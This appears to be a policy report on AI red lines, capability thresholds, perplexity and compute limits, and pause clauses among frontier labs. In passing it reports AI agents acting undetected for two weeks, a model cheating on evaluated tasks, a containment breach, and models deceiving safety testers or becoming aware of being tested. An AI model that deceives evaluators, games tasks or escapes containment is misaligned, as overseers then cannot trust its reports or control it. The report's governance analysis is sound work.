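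An inspector can check the first line against the lab's records and find a violation on the day it happens, probably before any harm. The clearest evidence that a lab has crossed the second is the loss of control itself, and by then a penalty comes too late. Before that, the inspector can only estimate how likely a loss of control is, and the science behind such estimates is poor. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, points out that Amodei himself acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Even after control is lost, a developer may not notice. According to Senator Bernie Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done.

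The Beijing scientists anticipated part of this problem. Their fifth red line forbids any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four. If a model can do that, it may pass a safety test by deceiving the testers. The fifth line helps keep tests for the other four reliable, but inspectors would find it the hardest to check, since a model that crosses it is good at hiding that it has.

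Conduct lines have their own weakness, which is that labs can keep to the wording and defeat the purpose. An employee who approves every training run without reading the request satisfies the first line in the example. A proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, which Willison (2026) quotes, has a similar gap. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could. Howard argues that by definition the frontier would then not advance. But a second lab could use the top model to build a better one, and the frontier would have moved. That lab would have to stop in its turn, and a third could overtake it. (Howard does not want to slow self-improvement at all. He offered the rule as what people who do want that ought to support.)

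Many published red lines fall between the two sorts because they forbid AI systems from having a certain ability, as the Beijing line on cyberattacks does. Testers can look for an ability before it causes harm, so if a good test exists, these lines are easier to apply than a ban on losing control.

### What the lists forbid

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is broader and less definite than the Beijing statement. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign, and more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed the call. It asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and gives ten examples of possible lines without endorsing any. Six concern how people use AI, and four concern what AI systems can do.

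| Subject | Beijing statement, 2024 | Global Call examples | Sanders–Casar summary, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | No system able to do either without human approval and assistance | No system able to do either without human authorisation | Not named |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No substantial help in designing them | No deployment of systems that help develop them | Not named |
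| Cyberattacks | No ability to carry out seriously harmful attacks autonomously | No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Agency supervises removal of the ability |
| Human control | No undue power-seeking; no misleading of designers or regulators | No system that people cannot shut down at once | Ban on systems able to disempower humanity |
| General ability at or above human level | Not named | Not named | Banned |
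| Military and state uses | Not named | Limits on nuclear command, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Not named |

Cyberattacks and human control appear in all three lists. Weapons of mass destruction and self-improvement appear in both longer lists. The Global Call reports that the same six subjects, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons, came up independently at each of its workshops. This is some evidence of agreement on subjects, though the campaign chose the workshops and is judging its own results.

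The Global Call and the Beijing statement both set a red line on AI self-improvement, but they draw it in different places. Suppose a model designs, trains and tests its successor by itself, and an employee approves the work after reading a one-page summary. The lab has stayed within the Global Call's line because a human authorised the work, but it has crossed the Beijing line, which requires human approval "and assistance". Negotiators who adopted "the self-improvement line" from these lists would still have to decide whether human approval is enough or whether people must also take part in the work.

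Few developers have accepted any of these red lines as companies. Of the 20 that signed the Seoul commitments, only Z.ai, which signed them as Zhipu.ai, is among the organisations supporting the Global Call. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind signed as individuals, which does not commit their employers. Z.ai's signature commits it to little, since the text calls for government action and contains no promise by a developer. The scientists behind the Beijing lines presented them to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including the founder of 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* records enthusiasm from the officials, but no company at the presentation undertook to follow the lines.

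The campaign counts the developers' own safety frameworks as an early form of red line, and cites OpenAI's pledge to halt at its "critical" level. But OpenAI may resume once its safeguards are good enough, so the pledge sets a capability threshold and doesn't permanently prohibit anything.

The Global Call describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, and presents this as an advantage. There is some support for this view, since the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, when they agreed on little else. But Downs and colleagues warned about this kind of agreement, because a government that had no plan to let a machine make launch decisions gave up nothing by agreeing.

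### Full self-improvement and the case for a ban

The closest a frontier company has come to naming a red line for the whole industry concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the full form as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". By 30 November he was calling the full form "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He added that today's models cannot do it but may be able to in the near future.

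This statement has two of the four parts of a red line, since it names an act and addresses every company. It does not specify what evidence would show a crossing or what consequence would follow, and it calls the act "ill-advised" rather than prohibiting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) does ask for legislation that would set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", chiefly through a compulsory waiting period. The waiting period would turn part of an outcome line into a conduct line, because an inspector can check dates.

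Critics think the line is in the wrong place. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams (2026), says the proposals would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". The definition would allow this, because if the forbidden state is no human involvement, a lab can go from doing half of its research with AI to doing nearly all of it without crossing the line. Anthropic has already moved in this direction. It disclosed in its stock market filing that Claude writes over 90 per cent of the company's code, according to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

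The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop the pursuit immediately and to press for binding law that makes its competitors stop too. Casar answered the November essay by repeating his call to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the labs to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but doesn't know where the edge is. Amodei would slow down, but Häggström says he has to stop the car. The comparison also applies to drafting red lines. If nobody can locate the dangerous point, a line drawn at that point protects no one, so drafters have to put it well short, where it will also forbid some harmless work.

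Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this last point. thezvi objects that Amodei never explains how the company would find out that it was wrong, and asks whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, then he objects only to a unilateral ban and would accept a joint one. Otherwise, the disagreement is about the danger itself, and coordination would not settle it.

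The point about authoritarian states also counts against Amodei's own speed limit, since an American waiting period would bind Chinese developers no more than an American ban would. He can reply that a delay of weeks would reduce a lead much less than a permanent prohibition. Sanders and Casar's bill would address the problem by directing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, though neither measure is certain to work. The bill may not become law, as Axios reported in September that its support was unclear.

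### A line that one company holds

Some red lines restrict what customers do with a model, and one developer has had to choose between such a line and a sale. The Global Call reports that Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Defense Department restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the company refused to lift those limits in early 2026. It also reports that over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits.

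Anthropic's restrictions were narrower than the campaign's examples. A restriction on "domestic" surveillance leaves out the surveillance of foreigners, and a weapon that is not "fully autonomous" can still lack the meaningful human control and clear accountability that the Global Call asks for. The two broader lines already had wide support on paper. For example, all 193 UNESCO member states had adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance.

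OpenAI then accepted its own terms with the department. A replacement contract like this preserves the first company's red line only if its text explicitly forbids the same acts. If a clause allowed any lawful use, the limits would change whenever the law did, and the customer is part of the government that interprets the law. The supplier also needs a way to detect and stop forbidden uses. Otherwise, the two contracts could contain identical restrictions but give very different protection.

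How long one company's refusal holds depends largely on how many other companies could do the work. If there are four such rivals and each is independently 80 per cent likely to refuse, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so the customer will probably find a seller. With only two rivals, the chance that both refuse rises to 64 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and in practice the decisions would not be independent. Pressure from employees at several companies could make the rivals more likely to refuse together. But the last company willing to sell has a financial incentive not to refuse, because it can charge more when the customer has no alternative.

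One company's refusal to sell a model for surveillance achieves less than one lab's refusal to run a dangerous kind of training. A lab that declines the training removes its own share of the risk, whatever other labs do. But if one of five suppliers refuses a surveillance customer and another supplies an equally good model, the surveillance goes ahead. The refusing company has avoided taking part, delayed the customer somewhat and perhaps made the request public. Preventing the surveillance requires the other suppliers to refuse too, or a legislature to prohibit the customer from carrying it out.

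### Whether an unmeasured line is only a slogan

When Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes him describing the call as "the most incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric". The same complaint applies to any red line without a measurable crossing point, because a company can announce it, carry on as before and deny ever having crossed it.

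Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project take the objection further, and their argument implies that a vague red line can be worse than none. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so approving models case by case could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams).

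IDAIS accepted that its red lines needed work and called for ways to test them before there was a meaningful risk of a crossing. It also put the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that the Venice meeting later in 2024 specified that developers must show this to their domestic authorities. A line that is vague or hard to measure would protect a developer if inspectors had to prove a crossing, but under this rule it keeps the model off the market. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes a strict version of the rule from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said at the first meeting in 2023 that developers who cannot demonstrate safety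 "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop". If nobody can yet demonstrate safety, the rule amounts to a ban, and a regulator who accepts weak demonstrations to avoid a ban would be approving systems without establishing that they are safe.

The usual reply to the slogan objection is that stating a line discourages labs from crossing it, even when nobody can measure the crossing exactly. The strength of this effect depends on how likely observers are to agree that a lab has crossed. Suppose a lab gains 2 by crossing and loses 10 in customers, staff and political goodwill if observers agree that it has. With no stated line, it keeps the 2. With a vague line, observers might agree one time in ten, so the lab expects to lose 1 and still comes out ahead. It is deterred only when the chance of agreement exceeds 20 per cent. A vague line therefore has some effect, but a lab with enough to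 gain will still cross it.

Events so far are consistent with this. Senator Bernie Sanders's office quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development, and presents the ban as a way to hold them to their word. The Future of Life Institute uses Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement against it in the same way. Without the promises, these critics would have had less to cite. But in 2026, as the institute also notes, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unsafe development, so the prospect of criticism did not keep it to the original terms.

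A stated line can also be tested without measuring any model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who liked the November essay but distrusts Anthropic's lobbying, proposed that someone write the strong federal bill Amodei describes. Anthropic would then have to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

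## Capability thresholds and how they are measured

The bill that Bullock wants someone to write would need numerical limits. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that one of the five rules Amodei proposed on 30 November would allow the training or use of a model to be blocked if its capabilities exceed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Such limits are capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which stated safeguards are required. Unlike a red line, a threshold lets a developer continue once its safeguards are good enough. The parties to a joint threshold therefore have to agree on how to measure ability and on what to do when a model reaches the threshold.

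### From a test score to a safeguard

To apply a capability threshold, a developer chooses a measure of ability, sets a level on it, tests its models at stated times, compares the scores with that level, and applies a safeguard if a model has reached it. No existing agreement specifies which of these steps may differ between developers and which must be the same, so the division here is this report's own analysis. The numbers are illustrative.

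Suppose labs A and B want to know how much their models help novices with dangerous work in biology. Novices with the tools of 2021 complete 5 per cent of the test tasks, novices with today's public tools complete 20 per cent, and novices with A's new model complete 25 per cent. A can report that its model adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools or 5 over today's. Each lab may run extra tests, but they can compare results only if they use the same tasks, scoring method and baseline.

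Parties can set different thresholds and still be compared, as long as they use the same test. If party A acts at a score of 30 and party B at 50, B tolerates more risk. But if each party writes its own test, their thresholds can't be compared, even if both are set at 50. Negotiators who can agree on only a shared test or a shared threshold should therefore choose the test, although a weakest-link obligation, where safety depends on the least careful party, also needs a common maximum threshold.

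Testing frequency is easier to negotiate. Suppose a model's score rises by 4 points a month during training and the agreed threshold is 50. A lab that tests monthly can overshoot by up to 4 points before it notices, and one that tests quarterly by up to 12. The agreement could let each lab choose its interval, as long as the monthly tester acts at 46 and the quarterly tester at 38. All labs have to follow the same rule on whether tests cover models in internal use, because a lab that tests only before release could use a dangerous model in its own research for months.

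A model that passes 45 of 100 tasks could, allowing for chance, have a true pass rate from about 35 to 55 per cent, so the parties need one rule for whether a doubtful result counts as crossing the threshold. They also need a minimum standard of effort in testing, because most models do better with extra tools and repeated attempts. Without that standard, a lab could test half-heartedly, get a lower score and postpone its own obligations.

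Labs can differ most in their safeguards. One lab might block dangerous answers and another might check its customers' identities. But their safeguards must all meet the same standard, such as a limit on the share of determined attackers who get past them.

### One word, several levels

The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared their policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, and seven covered how to draw out a model's full ability during tests. The table gives the levels of five companies as they stood then. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its policy, so its row shows the old version.

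| Company and level | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Equals a mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people | Automates research fully, or achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
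| Microsoft, High | Helps an expert with a new threat, or someone with a science education with a known one | Does several days' general work alone, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level |
| Microsoft, Critical | Helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for the low-skilled | Automates research fully at a fraction of the labour cost |
| Amazon, Critical | Enables a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Replaces human researchers fully |
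| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Automates the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost |
| Anthropic (v2.2), CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and deploy weapons | Automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher |

If a model enabled someone with a chemistry degree but no weapons training to reliably produce and deploy a known biological weapon, and could do nothing worse, OpenAI and Microsoft would rate it High, but Amazon would rate it Critical. If the three companies jointly promised to stop training at the "critical" level, Amazon would have to stop and the other two could continue.

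This doesn't make Amazon the strictest of the three, because OpenAI already requires safeguards before it deploys a model at its High level, and Amazon promises them at its Critical level. The two companies have similar duties here under different names. The difference becomes a problem when negotiators copy the word "Critical" into a joint text without the definitions. They would have less trouble with AI research, where all three companies set Critical at or near full automation. But OpenAI's alternative test is about speed, and a lab could meet it while people still did part of the work.

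Some of the thresholds measure different things. The cyber threshold of Magic, a smaller developer, includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to discover new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure. xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This tests safeguards, so a far more capable model could pass with the same rate of refusals. The 1 in 20 limit is also not especially low. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 20 rewordings would give a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

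Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares novices who have its model with novices who have the tools available in 2021, whereas Amazon compares its model with other publicly available research and existing tools. If existing tools include rivals' models, every release raises the baseline for the next company. Five companies could each add 5 points to what novices can do, 25 points in all, without any of them crossing a 10-point threshold. A joint agreement therefore needs a baseline with a fixed date, even if each company's own policy works well enough without one.

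### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued for OpenAI's proposal to compare developers by a shared measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. He also proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

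Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into two principles on 30 November. The first is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which can change as confidence in safety techniques increases and human capabilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September.

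For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely partly on chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects methods of checking a model's intentions to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. He gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a milestone.

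A good reason to put monitorability first is that developers who cannot tell what a model is doing cannot trust its scores on the other tests. But a safeguard for models beyond the limit is difficult to demonstrate when nobody is allowed to build those models. The evidence would have to come from models just below the limit, and monitoring that works on those might fail on more capable ones. Setting the limits close together would help, because the evidence would then have to apply only to models slightly more capable than those tested.

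The proposal leaves most of the bargaining undone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the milestone is also undefined. Of the five steps, OpenAI has offered a measure and outlined a safeguard, but has not set a level, a testing schedule or a rule for comparison.

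### How perplexity works

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. To calculate perplexity, testers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is about 4. This score represents the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

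OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 1.39 in this example. On its main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. After OpenAI upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, it began getting answers to open mathematical problems that it had been giving its models for over a year. These scores mean that the geometric average of the probabilities a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7, where that average would be about 50 per cent.

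Free Press Journal reports the claim that OpenAI does not know which capabilities will emerge and may not be testing for them. This is the strongest argument for using perplexity. A company can test for help with weapons only if someone has thought to write the test, while a general score can give warning of abilities that nobody has listed. However, the score doesn't show which abilities are coming. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores (quoted by thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A limit of 0.7 would therefore be a place to stop and look, and there is no evidence yet that danger starts there.

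### Why two labs' scores may not match

Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In the example, the model gave the three-token text a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64, so its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If another lab's tokenizer splits the same text into two tokens, and its model also gives the whole text a probability of 1/64, that model's perplexity is the square root of 64, which is 8. The second score is twice the first even though both models predicted the text equally well.

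The labs could remove this difference by averaging over characters, which are the same however a lab splits the text. Scores would still depend on the choice of text, since computer code, for example, is often more predictable than conversation. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal codebase. A rival's model would be at a disadvantage on code written in OpenAI's house style. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki lists the same weakness but believes that developers can find comparable measures if they commit to transparency.

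A shared limit would require a common set of test texts that no lab has trained on. It would also have to guard against labs deliberately scoring worse. A lab close to the limit could leave similar texts out of its training data, so that its model predicted the test set badly but remained just as capable elsewhere. Changing the texts regularly and keeping their subjects secret would make this tactic harder.

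Even a perfectly comparable perplexity score would leave out much of what makes a model capable. Developers calculate perplexity on the base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training. Later training and extra reasoning time can make a model much more capable without changing that score. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20 per cent of attempts and can recognise a correct answer. Ten independent attempts raise its chance of solving the problem to 89 per cent, while its perplexity stays the same.

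The effect has been large in practice. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have restrained very little of it. (Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI trends, suspects that the shape of the chart is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited.)

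Some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of 0, and nobody knows what the lowest possible score is. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller improvements will bring larger jumps in intelligence. Limits at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 might look evenly spaced but allow a much bigger jump at each step than the one before.

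OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which answers some of these objections. According to thezvi, Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability but has not named a specific alternative. The two approaches fit together fairly well. A common perplexity score could serve as a rough trigger for requiring developers to run a wider set of capability tests, and the results could determine which safeguards they need.

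### The dispute over a compute threshold

Another way to decide who must run such tests is to count compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as FLOPs. A developer can estimate this before training starts, when capability can't yet be tested. The number is also easy to bargain over, and a dispute about it began in October 2026.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, claimed on 17 October that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. He warned that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, after Amodei's essay, he said Anthropic's lobbyists were seeking the 10²⁵ figure although frontier models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred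 times as many, according to OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*. He called this regulatory capture, meaning that a company uses regulation to hold back its competitors.

David Sacks's economic argument is that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million.

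Anthropic's reply to critics of its draft bill does not list the compute figure among their main criticisms. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, responded on 18 October, the day after Sacks's first post, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). He named four main criticisms, which thezvi quotes in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*: the bill's effect on state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that triggers that power, and whether the draft took account of the summer's incidents.

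Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 predates the dispute but comes closest to an answer. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The table applies both figures and this size test to four hypothetical developers, on the assumption that "very large" means above 10²⁵ operations.

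| Developer | 10²⁵ alone | 10²⁷ alone | 10²⁵ with the size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company: 3 × 10²⁷ operations, $20 billion AI revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large technology company: 10²⁶ operations, $2 billion AI revenue | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $20 million AI revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up adapting another company's 2 × 10²⁵ model, $5 million AI revenue | Covered, on Sacks's reading | Not covered | Not covered |

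Sacks's complaint about start-ups is right if the bill uses compute alone, but not if it keeps the size test. Baker Botts describes the bill as putting the framework's ideas into law, which suggests that the test survived but doesn't prove it. Sacks wrote that a company adapting an open model "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", so he may have been inferring this from the draft. The large technology company in the second row is a stronger example, because the lower figure would cover it with or without the size test.

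Either threshold would cover Anthropic, so choosing the lower one adds nothing to its own obligations and may burden its competitors. That is a reason to be suspicious of its choice, though there is also a safety case for a low threshold. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁶ in three years, which is below the higher threshold. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made a related argument for using perplexity, which reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations does not.

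Both figures could be useful if they carried different duties. Developers above 10²⁵ might only have to report the training run and take a standard set of tests, while heavier duties would depend on the test results. Negotiators could then trade over the exact number with much less at stake, since a start-up just above it would face a few days of testing instead of the full set of rules.

### When a number gets old

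A threshold can go out of date even if its number stays the same. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. In 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

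Suppose companies had agreed to strengthen their safeguards at 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold on one reading and far above it on the other two. Drafters who wrote such a clause when models rarely cheated would probably have seen no need for a rule on scoring cheating. Neither extreme is obviously correct, because cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task, but it does show that the model can get around its instructions, which also matters for safety.

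Thresholds based on harm can also become outdated. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government ask a court to block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Cimino said these figures came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. thezvi argues that they are too high because the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything. This is somewhat overstated, since the draft would require a company to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and the blocking power depends on future risk as well as past damage. But the government would still have to persuade a judge that an attack with modest losses showed a risk of a billion-dollar one.

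An obvious remedy is to fix the duty and the testing procedure but let the parties update the threshold. Every developer would have to run the same tests and apply safeguards at the current threshold, and none could negotiate an exemption from either requirement. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a useful version of this. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier must therefore define another.

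Changing the threshold can weaken a fixed duty, because the threshold determines how much the duty demands. If a lab could have it raised from 50 to 60 when its model scored 52, the duty would have little effect. OpenAI's principles are open to this problem because both developments OpenAI names, better safety techniques and more capable people, are reasons to loosen a limit, and it names no finding that would tighten one. Whatever procedure the parties use for changes, a new threshold should apply only to models whose training has not begun, so that nobody chooses it to suit a particular test result. A stricter threshold could take effect sooner.

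The testing procedure cannot stay completely fixed either, as the readings for GPT-5.6 Sol show. The parties could agree in advance that, when a new ambiguity appears, they will use the reading that triggers safeguards earliest until they settle the question. This would cause some false alarms but give the labs a reason to settle it quickly.

They could also keep a set of older models and run every new version of the test on them. If the old threshold was 50, and a model that scored 50 on the old test scores 35 on the new one, then the equivalent new threshold is roughly 35. Setting it at 45 would relax the threshold, and a lab that proposed this would have to justify it as a relaxation.

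## Pause clauses and waiting periods

A pause clause is a promise to stop or delay training, deployment or internal use when a stated trigger occurs. A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold needs better safeguards, and the clause specifies in advance which of these activities it must stop if it doesn't have them yet.

### The six parts of a pause clause

Suppose five labs sign this clause: "If any party's model passes the agreed cyberattack test, all parties will stop training models of that size or larger for at least 30 days, and until the joint auditor finds that their safeguards meet the agreed standard." The clause specifies a trigger (the test result), an activity to pause (training models of that size or larger), the parties bound (all five), a duration (at least 30 days), a release condition (adequate safeguards) and who decides whether that condition is met (the auditor).

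Real pause proposals often leave out some terms. In 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). The letter specified an activity and a duration, but the pause was to start immediately, regardless of any test results.

No existing agreement classifies these parts as fixed or tradable. The table does, based on what would happen if one lab got easier terms than the rest.

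| Part | Classification | If one lab had easier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixed | It would keep working on a model that had stopped the others |
| Activities covered | Fixed core, tradable beyond it | It could move the dangerous work to an activity it had not promised to stop |
| Parties bound | Fixed | An exempt lab would gain the lead and could still cause the harm |
| Duration | Tradable above a minimum | It would restart a little sooner, by a number of days everyone can count |
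| Release condition | Fixed | It would restart with weaker safeguards |
| Who decides | Fixed | It could declare its own pause over |

The release condition, which determines when a lab may resume training, is the part of a pause clause that labs are most likely to underrate. Suppose labs A and B both stop training on 1 March. A may resume when its model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and B when its model refuses 99 per cent. If A meets its condition on 1 April and B on 1 June, A gets two months of training that B does not. B can foresee this, so it will either refuse to sign or ask for A's looser condition.

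A pause's duration and its release condition can also conflict. The example clause requires a pause of "at least 30 days, and until" the auditor is satisfied, so the pause lasts for years if nobody solves the problem. If "or" replaced "and", the pause would end after 30 days even if the model were still dangerous. Labs will find the "or" version much easier to sign.

Some designs bind one party at a time. Under Jeremy Howard's rule, only the lab with the top model would have to stop using it for frontier research. In the post that Willison quotes, Howard argues that giving everyone else access to that model also avoids a dangerous imbalance of power. The rule might spread power more evenly, but it exempts every other lab from the pause.

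### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed scheme for a joint pause dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
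3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and puts safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

During the pause, developers stop training, including fine-tuning, and stop deployment. They also restrict access to similar models that customers already use and hold back related research papers. Nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are public, so the parties would also have to promise not to publish the weights of frontier models. That duty would start when they signed, perhaps years before any pause.

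Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible measures of whether models are "similar", but do not choose one. The choice affects which developers must pause. If "similar" means at least half the compute of the failed model, a rival that used 60 per cent of that compute has to pause, while one that used 40 per cent can continue.

The standard for resuming should probably be stricter than the standard for pausing. Suppose developers must pause when a model scores 50 or higher on a test whose results vary by 5 points through chance. If they could resume at 49, they might stop and restart work on a model that had not changed. Requiring a score below 40 would prevent this.

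The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in who can make a developer comply.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Who allows them to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself | Money or prestige may matter more than public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A contract, with penalties | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
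| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one outside body, which runs the tests | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
| Legal duty | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | The regulator | Laws take time, and developers may lobby to weaken them |

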